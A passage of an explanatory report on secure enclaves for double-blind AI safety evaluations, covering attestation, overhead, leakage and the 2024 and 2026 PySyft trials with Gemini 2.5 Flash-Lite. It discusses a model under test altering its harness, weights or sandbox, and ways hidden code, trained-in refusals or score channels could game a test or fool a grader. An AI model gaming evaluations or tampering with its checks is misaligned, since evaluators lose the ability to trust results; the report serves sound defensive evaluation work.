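An institute needs reports from both the main processor and the GPU, since a secure main processor could still be passing prompts to a GPU with its protections switched off. *OpenPcc* sends both sets of evidence to an Intel service, which returns a single signed token. That takes about two seconds, or a little over three the first time. The client's own checks take another 1.5 milliseconds.

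### What attestation leaves out after launch

Attestation describes the software that the machine loaded. Asad and colleagues say that attestation of the initial state "says nothing about runtime state". If an attacker later exploits a bug and takes control of the operating system, a report requested afterward would have a fresh nonce but the same launch measurement as before.

In discussing future uses, Trask and colleagues speculate about a stronger safeguard. If a highly capable model under test tried to alter its harness (the software that runs the test), its weights or its sandbox, they write, "the enclave hash would no longer match attestation" and the machine would stop immediately. That outcome doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe earlier in the paper.

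The hardware calculates the launch measurement once, as it loads the software. If the model later rewrote part of the harness in memory, the next report would still contain the old measurement. The launch measurement doesn't cover the weights at all, because in the paper's procedure the developer uploads them after the enclave has started and both sides have checked its report.

If the measurement doesn't match the expected value, the institute can withhold its prompts and a key management system can withhold the weights, but the mismatch doesn't stop the machine. By the time a model is running, both the prompts and the weights have already been sent. AMD offers an option that blocks an enclave from starting if its measurement differs from a value the owner signed in advance, but that check also happens only once, at launch.

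An institute could build something closer to what the paper describes. Linux has a feature that checks each block of a disk against a known hash whenever the system reads it, so altered harness files on that disk would fail the check. A separate program could also hash the weights at intervals and shut the machine down if they changed. Attestation would then show that these safeguards were present at launch. But a model that had taken control of the operating system might be able to disable them, and this is most likely to happen during a test of hacking ability. It would be sensible to add checks from outside the enclave, such as strict limits on its network connections.

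### How much speed an enclave costs

Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's 2023 article for their claim that running an H100 in this mode adds less than 5% overhead, but the article doesn't give that figure. It says that performance stays close to normal when a task involves a lot of computation for each piece of data, and that the encrypted link to the main processor ran at roughly 4 gigabytes per second.

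Measurements roughly support the claim. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) reported a slowdown below 5% for most typical requests. Two months later, an updated version of the study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), added the newer H200 chip and raised the figure to 7%. On the H100, a model with 8 billion weights produced text 6.9% more slowly, one with 14 billion was 4.6% slower, and one with 70 billion showed no measurable slowdown.

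That last result may understate how much protection slows a model. The largest model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second with or without protection. The GPU calculates at normal speed in an enclave, and the extra time comes from encrypting data and commands as they move between chips. When the calculation is that slow, encryption adds only a small fraction to the total time.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives more detailed measurements for Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips. It compares the same workloads on one machine with protection on and off. With protection on, a 229-billion-weight model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, but a small model on one GPU lost between 34% and 39% with standard, unmodified software.

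That larger loss comes from how the main processor reads back each new token. Normally the GPU works on the next token during this copy, but in an enclave it sits idle until the copy finishes. The enclave also adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the main processor submits to the GPU. In another test, a popular program submitted about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, adding roughly 2.2 milliseconds per step. Bundling the instructions nearly eliminates this delay. In a synthetic test, protection made each step 2.41 times as long without bundling and 1.04 times as long with it. With software changes that address both problems, the loss for a larger model on one GPU was about 1% or less in most tests.

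The loss also depends on the length of the answers. With inputs of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, it was 14.4% when the model generated 256 tokens and 1.1% when it generated 2,048. GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process a prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. The loss in a safety test may be at the high end of this range, because refusals tend to be short.

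NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. Its table for a 397-billion-weight model on a Blackwell chip shows losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, most of them above 2%. *OpenPcc* measured a median loss of 3.8% in text generation on an H100, an older chip. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid's company makes attestation software, so all the Blackwell figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The results are similar, though, and Asad and Grunseid published the unflattering ones too.

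These differences matter little to an institute. If the answers to the 1,000 biology prompts average 500 tokens and the machine normally produces 2,500 tokens per second, the test takes a little over three minutes without protection and about five and a half with the worst loss of 39%. Speed matters much more to a developer who wants to serve the public from enclaves all day. It would also matter in training, where Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 10% to 13% in the better configurations.

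### How large a model can be

Memory is a tighter limit than speed. The type of H100 that Trask and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes, enough for about 40 billion weights at two bytes each if no space is set aside for working memory. Zhu and colleagues had to compress their 70-billion-weight model to a quarter of its usual size to fit it on a single chip. The largest models have trillions of weights and need many chips.

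When several GPUs in one machine share a model, the data passing between them also needs protection. On the H100 generation, NVIDIA offers a mode that places eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them under one enclave. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but this mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to save time. Blackwell machines can encrypt those links across up to eight GPUs. This is a recent addition, since the feature list for NVIDIA's version 580 driver included only single-GPU protection for Blackwell.

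Eight of the Blackwell chips that Asad and Grunseid tested together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights would fit at one byte per weight, with some working memory left over, but not at two bytes per weight. One machine can therefore hold some very large models if the developer is willing to compress them. The institute would then need to know whether the public also gets the compressed version.

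Running one model across several machines is harder. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly over the network, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. The data has to go from the GPU to its machine's main processor, then to the other machine's main processor, and then to the other GPU, using the slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid explain the problem but didn't measure the slowdown. Trask and colleagues list clusters of many machines as future work.

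NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, may ease this limit. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts every data connection in a rack, and NVIDIA markets the technology to developers of the most advanced models in *Confidential AI Solutions*. If a rack of 72 GPUs can work as one enclave, memory should no longer be an obstacle for most models. Speed measurements so far cover at most eight GPUs in one machine.

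Google uses its own AI chips, called TPUs, in a private AI service, and Apple has built one on its own processors. *OpenPcc* objects that in both cases the company running the service also vouches for the hardware. VentureBeat names AMD's Helios, which uses open standards, as an alternative to NVIDIA's rack. For accelerators with no protection of their own, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the accelerator to the main processor's enclave and blocking all other access to the accelerator. They warn that this is "not airtight", because data travels between the processor and the accelerator unencrypted.

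A developer that normally uses unsupported chips could adapt its inference code to run on NVIDIA chips. The attestation would then accurately describe the adapted version, but the institute would need separate evidence that the original code behaves the same way.

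## Running a test when both sides keep secrets

An enclave protects its user from whoever operates the machine. In a double-blind evaluation, where neither side sees the other's secrets, the enclave has two users who also need protection from each other. The basic solution is for both sides to agree on the program the enclave will run before they let it use their secrets.

### From one user to two

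Computer scientists often introduce this kind of task with the millionaires' problem, which Andrew Yao posed in 1982. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither will say how much money they have. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave can settle the question. One millionaire launches an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program and check that the enclave's signed measurement matches it before they send in their bank balances.

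The result still reveals something. If Alice has \$3 million and learns that Bob is richer, she knows that he has more than \$3 million. If Bob agreed to repeat the comparison, Alice could enter made-up numbers and halve the range of his possible balances each time. Starting from a range of \$10 million, 20 comparisons would give her the balance to within \$10, even though the enclave worked correctly. The two sides therefore have to agree on how often the program runs as well as what it does.

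Cryptographic methods can solve the same problem without special chips, but they are too slow for large models. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take almost five years.

### The seven steps

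Trask and colleagues turned the enclave solution into a seven-step procedure, which Google DeepMind and two evaluators tried in 2026. It uses PySyft, OpenMined's software for running approved code on data that the code's author cannot see. The biology test would go like this:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the institute prepares its prompts and scoring code. They confirm that they want to run the test.
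2. One side launches an enclave, for example on Google's cloud service, and pays for it. The enclave starts with its firmware, drivers, operating system and PySyft.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
4. Each side can upload a mock asset, which is a fake version of its secret for the other side to practise with. The developer's could be a tiny model that accepts the same inputs and returns nonsense. The institute's could be five harmless questions in the right format. If the model has a standard interface, they can skip this step.
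5. Each side uploads its real secret and its code over an encrypted connection. Either side may redact parts of its code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand. The host then shuts the enclave down.

In this order, both secrets enter the enclave before the two sides finish reviewing the code, so the secrets are safe only if PySyft never runs unapproved code. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, more cautious version, in which the secrets are transferred only after both sides have approved the code. An institute should prefer that order, because its prompts then never enter a machine holding code that it has rejected.

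Trask and colleagues say that the only special power a side gains by hosting the enclave is the ability to switch it off. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a host can also pause the enclave and delay or block its messages. These powers don't let the host read anything, but they matter if both sides are supposed to receive the score. A developer hosting the enclave could see a bad score, block the institute's copy, blame a technical fault and try again with a more cautious model. The institute can prevent this by hosting the enclave itself or by insisting that only it receives the score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar procedure that publishes the result in a public log.

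### Code that neither side will show

Unlike the millionaires, who can read their whole program, each side in a double-blind evaluation has to approve code that it can only partly read. The inference code is secret, and the scoring code may be too.

Trask and colleagues' solution is an allow-list. Every program is made of smaller functions, and the smallest are too ordinary to be secret. Inference code often consists mostly of calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, and anyone can look up how PyTorch adds two tables of numbers. The secret is which functions the developer calls and in what order. The developer can therefore black out the code that reveals this, and a tool called syft-restrict verifies that the blacked-out code calls only functions on an agreed list. The list allows local calculations but not functions that use the network or write data where it could leave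 the enclave. If none of the listed functions can send data out, code built only from them can't either.

This protects secrecy only if nobody can get around the check. PySyft runs Python, and Python programs can construct a function's name while running, so a tool that only searched the source code for forbidden names could miss one. Each listed function also has to be safe with every possible input. For example, a function that saves files is safe when it writes to the enclave's memory, but not when it writes to a folder that the host can read.

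Older versions of PySyft, up to 0.9.5, did not check submitted code for dangerous operations such as opening files or running system commands, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Syft package* (2026). Once someone approved the code, the server ran it. That left the human reviewer as the main safeguard, and a reviewer can't spot a problem in code that the author has blacked out. The 2026 trial used version 0.10, which the advisory does not cover.

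Applying an allow-list to a commercial model is also a lot of work. The 2026 team decided that rewriting the code for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to use only open-source functions was too big a job, so some of the code stayed hidden and was not limited to the list. AVERI, the nonprofit evaluator, accepted this.

Another approach restricts hidden code from the outside. Thijsman and colleagues put each side's code in its own sandbox inside the enclave. All parties agree on a manifest listing the permitted connections between sandboxes, and nobody can change it afterward. In the biology test, the developer's sandbox could only receive prompts and return answers. The institute would not need to know which functions the code called. In one test, a small model that recognises handwritten digits ran about 12% more slowly in the sandbox, and adding the enclave slowed it by only another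 2%. But the prototype ran on a CPU, and a large model would need a sandbox that also covers GPUs.

Separate sandboxes would also protect the weights better than an allow-list does. The scoring code needs the model's answers but not its weights. If it can access the weights, it could do arithmetic on them and report the result as a score. Trask and colleagues would limit the institute's hidden code to functions that do not leak intellectual property, but even addition leaks information about the weights if the program adds them up and releases the total.

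Neither method shows that the hidden code runs the model faithfully. Suppose the blacked-out code compares each prompt with a stored profile of biology questions and, when the match is close, raises the probability that the answer begins with a refusal. This takes only multiplication, addition and comparison, which any usable allow-list would have to permit. The score could fall from 4% to zero without any data leaving the enclave. The developer could also train the same behaviour into the weights, which the allow-list doesn't cover.

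Trask and colleagues say their method can make both sides "confident of the overall privacy and veracity of the evaluation". By veracity they mean that the computer runs the intended program. The allow-list supports only the claim about privacy. Attestation can show that the enclave ran the software both sides approved, but the institute approved some of that software without knowing what it does. To reduce this problem, the institute could ask the developer not to redact any of the code that handles a prompt before it reaches the model, since that is a natural place for an extra filter. The enclave could also sign a hash of the redacted code so that an inspector allowed to see that code could check it later.

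### What leaks through the results

Even if the code has no unauthorised way to send data out, the result itself carries information. The maximum amount depends on how many different results are possible. A token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 carries at most 17 bits, because $2^{17}$ is 131,072. If the institute receives 500 answers of 500 tokens each, they carry at most:

$$500 \times 500 \times 17 = 4{,}250{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 0.53 \text{ MB}$$

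A model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 400 gigabytes. Copying it out through the answers would take about 750,000 such tests. In practice it would take many more, because ordinary prose carries far less than 17 bits per token and answers full of random words would be obvious.

The limit rises sharply under grey-box access, where the tester also sees selected internal signals. If the institute received a two-byte probability for every possible token at every position, the same test would release about 65 gigabytes. The developer should therefore treat requests for probabilities very differently from requests for answers.

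Full answers are a small risk to the weights as a whole, but they can easily carry smaller secrets:

| What leaves the enclave | Maximum information | A secret that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 full answers | 0.53 MB | The developer's standing instructions to the model |
| 1,000 yes-or-no marks | 125 bytes | A 256-bit decryption key |
| One score out of 1,000 | About 10 bits | The number of layers in the model |
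| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether the model has a particular feature |

The decryption key is the most valuable of these. Sixteen tokens can carry a 256-bit key, and anyone with the key and a copy of the encrypted weights could run the model. The code that produces or scores answers should therefore never have access to the key.

Some secrets can leak without any malicious code, because a model may repeat private text from its input. Duddu and He gave three small open models documents containing sensitive details, then used queries designed to extract those details. In a question-answering task, the undefended models repeated sensitive details word for word in 57% to 100% of cases. Training the models to resist such queries, and having another model check each answer and rewrite any that leaked, cut the rate to about 1%. A safety test can't simply copy this defence, because the institute would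 then be grading rewritten answers instead of the model's own.

Answers also reveal the institute's prompts, since a model that explains how to grow a particular pathogen will probably name it. The answers should therefore go only to the institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses in the 2026 trials.

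A single score reveals much less, but a dishonest developer could still use it to send a message, because the hidden inference code processes every prompt and controls every answer. For example, the developer could program it to produce an even number of helpful answers if any prompt mentions anthrax, and an odd number otherwise. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that their sandboxes have the same weakness, since they provide "access control, not information-flow control". They suggest adding filters that check what passes through each permitted connection. A simple filter could round the score to a whole percentage, which would reduce the information it can carry from about 10 bits to less than 7.

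The host can also learn from timing, because longer answers take longer to generate. A developer hosting the test might be able to work out how many prompts the model refused. Duddu and He prevent this by having the model generate a fixed number of tokens every time and discarding the padding. This can take much more computation. If answers average 500 tokens and the fixed length is 2,000, the model has to generate four times as much text.

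Small leaks add up over repeated runs, as they did for Alice and Bob. At 10 bits per score, 26 runs could leak a 256-bit key. Comparing scores can also reveal individual results. If a model that gives repeatable answers helps on 40 of 1,000 prompts, and on only 39 after the institute removes one, it must have helped on the removed prompt.

A developer who gets a score for every new variant could pick the best one. The more serious danger for the institute is that the developer could use the scores to gradually fit the model to the test without seeing any of the questions.

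PySyft lets the owner of an asset limit approved code to a single run. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains that the software has only a few such rules and also relies on people to review the code. Each rule applies to only one piece of submitted code, so a slightly edited copy could get its own run if the reviewers approved it. It would be safer for the two sides to limit the total number of runs and amount of output for the whole project.

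They could also add random noise to the results, a method called differential privacy. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a page on the UK government's website, describes OpenMined's use of it in software for studying online platforms' recommendation systems. Differential privacy works well there because it hides how much any one person's data affected the result. It is less suitable for model weights, which are not a collection of separate people's records. Noise would also make it harder to tell a score of 4% from one of 3%.

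### Who grades the answers

In Trask and colleagues' diagram of the procedure, only aggregate scores leave the enclave. But when they tested Gemini on prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. Human experts can notice problems that the scoring instructions don't cover, such as a biology protocol that sounds convincing but wouldn't work, or a suspicious pattern of refusals.

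Reading the 1,000 biology answers at three minutes each would take 50 hours. MLCommons, the consortium that maintains AILuminate, uses more than 24,000 prompts in the full benchmark. Grading those answers by hand at the same rate would take about 1,200 hours, so MLCommons normally has a group of specially tuned AI models grade them instead.

A grading model can also run inside the enclave, so that nobody reads the answers and only the score comes out. Supporters call this an auditor in a box. Both sides have to trust the grader, which is easiest if it is an open model whose weights they can inspect and hash. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue that a capable model can replace a trusted third party if it has strict limits on its inputs and outputs, explicit controls on where information goes, and no memory of earlier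 tasks.

For the biology test, the grader should return only "yes" or "no" for each answer, and ordinary code should add up the results. Written comments could reveal the prompts and the institute's marking guide. Keeping the answers inside is also safer, since a successful answer may contain real instructions for making a weapon.

Grading errors are a bigger problem when the true score is low. Suppose the grader recognises 90% of useful answers but also marks 2% of the others as useful. If the model helped on 40 of the 1,000 prompts, the grader would count about 36 of those and wrongly count about 19 others, giving a score of 5.5% instead of 4%. If the model never helped, the score would still be about 2%. MLCommons warns that automatic grading of subjective criteria adds noise to its results.

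An open grader is also easier to fool. The developer can download the same model, search for wording that makes it mark dangerous answers as harmless, and train its own model to use that wording. Nobody would notice, because nobody reads the answers. The institute could keep the grader's instructions secret, but wording that exploits a weakness in the underlying model might work regardless of the instructions.

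A compromise is to let the grader mark everything and have staff check a sample. The enclave should choose the sample at random after the model has answered, so that the developer can't prepare for it. Staff could read every answer marked as useful, plus 300 of the rest. If they found no missed cases among the 300, the rule of three would put the miss rate among all the answers not marked as useful below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But this means releasing more than 300 full answers, so the compromise does more to save staff time than to protect secrecy.

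For a test of 1,000 prompts, it seems better to send all the answers to the institute and have experts grade them. This reveals little about a released model that customers can't already see through the ordinary interface. A grader inside the enclave is more useful for very large tests, or when the answers are too dangerous to release.

### Reusable building blocks

Most research systems for enclave audits use a procedure designed for one kind of test. If a second institute joins or the developer adds a separate grading model, the parties have to work out again who trusts what. *Cove* (2026) proposes building audits from reusable steps, each an attested computation, that the parties can combine into longer audits.

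Duddu and He's system gives a concrete example of how signed steps can fit together. The enclave signs a hash of the weights ($\sigma_{\text{model}}$) and a hash of the private input ($\sigma_{\text{input}}$). After the model answers, the enclave signs a hash that ties these statements to the system prompt and the output:

$$\sigma_{\text{answer}} = \text{Sign}\big(H(\text{system prompt},\, \sigma_{\text{input}},\, \sigma_{\text{model}},\, \text{output}),\, \text{nonce}\big)$$

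If a second model checks the answer, its signed statement includes $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$, so an outsider can trace the score back to the weights. Hashing an 8-billion-weight model took about a minute, but the enclave had to do it only once.

One signature can also cover many answers. The enclave hashes each of the 1,000 answers, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and signs the last one. If the developer later disputes the grading of one answer, the institute can reveal that answer along with ten of the intermediate hashes. Anyone can then confirm that the answer came from the signed test, while the other 999 stay secret. The enclave should add a random value to each answer before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short refusal and check whether its hash matched.

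*Cove* describes three uses, in order of increasing complexity: running a model with attested capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and letting two parties verify each other's capabilities. The open-source prototype demonstrates the confidential benchmark from start to finish. It runs on Intel's enclave technology through dstack, which checks a machine before releasing any keys to it, according to Phala's *dstack*.

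Reusable steps should make each new test faster, since reviewers can audit a step once and use it again. Trask and colleagues found that code review and legal agreements now delay double-blind tests more than computing speed does. But a flaw in a shared component would affect every audit built on it. zkSecurity's *phala dstack*, an outside security audit, found that dstack's production system included a program that hosts normally use to send commands to a virtual machine. The auditors also recommended further audits because they had not reviewed several related components.

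## Two trials between institutes and developers, 2024 and 2026

OpenMined has tested its enclave software twice with outside evaluators and AI developers. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) rehearsed a double-blind test using public stand-ins for their secrets. In 2026, Google DeepMind supplied a real commercial model, and two evaluators ran private prompts on it.

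### The 2024 rehearsal

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI had published in 2019, in place of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test. Each organisation kept its material on its own servers. The enclave ran separately in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

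In their 2024 report on the trial, Trask and colleagues describe changing firewall rules to connect the three sites, with explicit approval from the organisations at both ends of each link. A researcher then wrote the evaluation code using made-up versions of the model and data, and submitted it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it would run. The model and the five rows moved into the enclave only after staff at both organisations had read and signed the code. The researcher who started the run received the results, and the enclave shut down. A shared log let both sides review every action.

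The team published no score, and five questions were too few for a useful one. Even if a model passes all five safety prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 45%.

Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% writing the code together and approving it. Trask and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is getting organisations to agree on a computation, and that the computing delay is an ordinary engineering problem.

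They are probably right, but the 96% figure is weak evidence because computing time grows with the number of prompts and the size of the model, and this test used very few prompts and a very small model. Sending a 400-gigabyte model to an enclave over a one-gigabit connection would take about 53 minutes, which is longer than the whole 2024 session.

Approval would also take longer in a real test. The reviewers were reading code for a public model, so missing a leak would have done no harm. The 28 minutes also leaves out everything that happened before the call. The team had planned to measure how long each organisation took to authorise the trial but published no figure. With real secrets at stake, contracts and security reviews could easily take weeks, and a fair estimate of the human effort would have to include that earlier work.

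Trask and colleagues wanted later research to find ways to avoid the half-hour process. Participants had found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something like a web browser's lock icon for secure connections. That is a reasonable long-term goal, but the lock works because browser makers have agreed on what the browser must check, and evaluators and developers have no such agreement for enclave tests. Older versions of PySyft also ran whatever code the reviewers approved, so hurrying the reviewers would have weakened the main safeguard.

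Because the trial used stand-ins, it could not show whether Anthropic's security staff would let secret weights into an enclave alongside someone else's code. The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, and the team was still working on a way to hide a model's design from the person testing it. The team also warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could leak information about a model, a risk that a test on one GPU cannot reveal. OpenMined later acknowledged that the trial had missed its central aim, because neither organisation had protected a real secret.

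### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave

Google DeepMind announced the second round on August 27, 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, using prompts from MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as an unusually practical think tank that runs pilot audits to "go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". It is not a government institute and doesn't plan to become a regular auditor. Its focus on pilots made it a willing partner for a first attempt, and perhaps more tolerant of flaws than a regulator would be.

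AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and a single 80-gigabyte H100. The machine ran PySyft, NVIDIA's attestation tools, and Google's own software for serving Gemini models. Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through a channel that exists only inside the machine, so prompts did not have to cross a network to reach the model.

The weights went into the enclave uncompressed, which suggests they take up less than 80 gigabytes, unless the server kept some of them in the main processor's memory. Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, but the trial needed software that could run it on an NVIDIA chip.

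AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which MLCommons had never given to any model. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test. Afterward, it decrypted the answers and its staff judged them. As a member of the MLCommons working groups, AVERI had also helped define what counts as a violation.

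According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the group that developed AILuminate included technical experts from Google, Intel and NVIDIA, the companies that later supplied the model and the chips for the trial. Trask and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that data providers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms and that MLCommons did not share them "broadly" with working group members. The enclave could protect the prompts only once AVERI had encrypted them, so until then their secrecy depended on the kind of promise that enclaves are meant to replace.

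Isaac and colleagues present the method mainly as a defence against models seeing test questions in advance, but this model was at little risk of that. Its preview version came out on June 17, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*, more than a year before Google announced the trial. If Google tested a version it had already released, the reserve prompts could not have influenced the training, and the result would have been equally untainted if the prompts had gone through the ordinary interface. The benefit comes later, because MLCommons can use the same prompts on Google's future models. MLCommons needs prompts that no developer has seen, since it has already published 1,200 others as a demonstration set.

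### The Singapore test

Much less is publicly known about the Singapore test. Trask and colleagues say only that the private prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. They do not give the topics or languages, or say who judged the answers. OpenMined says this test also used a GPU enclave on Google Cloud. It refers readers to separate accounts by Google DeepMind, AVERI and MLCommons, but lists none by the Singapore institute.

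This is a pity, because the Singapore test is the only one of the three in which a government body used its own secret prompts on a secret model. A description of how its lawyers and security staff approved the arrangement would be more useful to other institutes than more detail about the chip.

Google and Singapore also had an existing relationship. *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact for the Public Good*, published in May 2026 by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes an existing project in which Google DeepMind, MLCommons and the country's media and technology regulator were researching safety benchmarks in several languages. It presents the project as part of a wider partnership. The trial shows that cooperative partners can complete a double-blind test. An institute working with a reluctant developer would have to negotiate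 the same code reviews and legal agreements without that goodwill.

### Gaps the team reported

Trask and colleagues report three weaknesses in the 2026 system. The most serious is that some of Google's proprietary inference code was neither open to inspection nor subject to the allow-list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but the paper does not record whether the Singapore institute did too.

The other two weaknesses concern attestation. Outsiders could not rebuild the system images, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, which the team acknowledges increases the trust evaluators must place in Google. Google publishes the operating system's source code and the measurements users should expect, and an outside party has validated the build process. But nobody without the private signing keys can confirm that the published measurements match the published code.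 The team plans to return to all of these problems.

The 2024 rehearsal was better designed in this respect, because Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave and neither was the developer whose model was supposedly under test. In 2026, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, built the operating system and vouched for the result, although the team also used NVIDIA's tools to check the GPU. The arrangement was also easier for Google because its weights never had to leave its own cloud, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a developer would send its weights to an enclave on another company's computers.

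### No published scores

Isaac and colleagues direct readers to the technical paper for the trial's findings, but the paper doesn't give the number of prompts, the running time, or any scores from either test. It's also unclear which version of the benchmark AVERI used, since Trask and colleagues call it 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

MLCommons normally publishes an overall safety grade for each system and a separate grade for each type of hazard, and it released public reports on 13 systems under version 1.0. In this trial, AVERI used only a selection of prompts, and people judged the answers instead of MLCommons' usual AI graders, so a score would not be comparable with the public grades. That may be a good reason not to publish one, but the team could have published it with that warning. Without a score, the 2026 tests give the public evidence about a procedure but not about how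 safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

OpenMined's team also did not report how long approval took, although a test with real secrets was a chance to measure it. The omission matters because Trask and colleagues, citing the 2024 trial, call legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. OpenMined's thanks to Google's security, legal and engineering staff suggest that many people were involved. The only published timing is still the 28-minute call about GPT-2.

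Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 trials also comes from people with a stake in their success. Half of the paper's 30 authors, including lead author Andrew Trask, list a Google affiliation. Trask is also affiliated with OpenMined, which names Google among PySyft's early funders. One author is from the Singapore institute. Nobody outside the project has published a check of the system, though these ties don't make the account unreliable, and the authors volunteered the gaps above.

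### How much of a first it was

Isaac and colleagues claim the world's first double-blind AI evaluations in their title, but in the text they narrow this to evaluations of a "proprietary, frontier class AI model". Trask and colleagues are more cautious still, saying they believe the trial was the first use of this technology to protect one organisation's frontier-class weights and another's closed benchmark at the same time.

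OpenMined's statement that every earlier AI evaluation forced one side to risk its secrets is too sweeping, and the 2026 paper itself cites a likely counterexample. MedPerf, a platform run by MLCommons, lets developers test medical AI on patient data that never leaves the hospital or other institution holding it. More recently, the platform tested encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space, the same service that hosted the Gemini trials. Two people who worked on these projects also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

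The 2024 team also claimed to have run the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. This claim and the 2026 one can both be true, because the 2024 trial protected no real secrets.

Other institutions keep test data secret without enclaves. In July 2026, NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced a programme that tests volunteers' AI models on hidden data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis. Its stated aim is to keep test data out of training. This protects the evaluator's data, but a company with valuable weights also needs to hide its model from the evaluator, which is harder.

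"Frontier-class" is the most doubtful part of the narrower claim. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report classes models of Flash size and below as the smaller members of the family, made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Flash-Lite was also no longer new, since Google had published test results for a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March 2026, five months before it announced the trial. Losing the weights of an older, smaller model would have harmed Google much less than losing those of its best one.

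The 2026 trial can fairly be described as the first publicly reported double-blind test of a major developer's commercial language model. It was an advance on the 2024 trial because Google let secret weights into an enclave running code that outsiders had a say in approving. A test of a flagship model would be far more useful to a government institute, but also far more demanding, because the weights are worth more and would probably need many GPUs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published two months after the trial was announced, includes independent external testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks, the areas where the evaluator and the developer both have the most to hide.

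## Linking the tested model to the model the public uses

Suppose the institute's enclave signs a statement that weights with the hash 7f3a scored 4% on the biology prompts. The hash identifies a file, but users of the developer's chatbot never receive that file. They send prompts to a server, which could be running a different model. Outsiders can't confirm which model it is by comparing answers, because they have no trusted copy of the secret model.

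To close this gap, the server has to prove which weights it is using, just as the test machine did. *Attestable Audits* describes running both the test and the public service in enclaves and using the hash to link them.

### From the audit to each answer

The method has three stages. In each one, the other parties check the enclave's attestation report before sending anything secret.

1. Prepare: The developer uploads its encrypted model. The enclave compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization), hashes both versions and returns the smaller one. The developer needs this stage only if the full model is too large for the audit machine.
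2. Audit: The developer uploads the compressed model, and the institute uploads its task set. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and releases one overall score.
3. Serve: A new enclave downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own attestation report. The developer uploads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the hash is wrong. Users then send encrypted prompts and get a signed statement with each answer.

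| Signed statement | What it links | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Hashes of the full and compressed models | Everyone, through the transparency log |
| Audit | Hashes of the compressed model and task set, and the score | Everyone, through the transparency log |
| Answer | Hash of the model, the prompt, the answer and the score | The user |

The transparency log is a public record that nobody can change without being detected. The researchers would also publish the enclave's software and build scripts, but not the weights, the task set or users' conversations. A user who gets a dangerous answer can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence of which model produced the answer.

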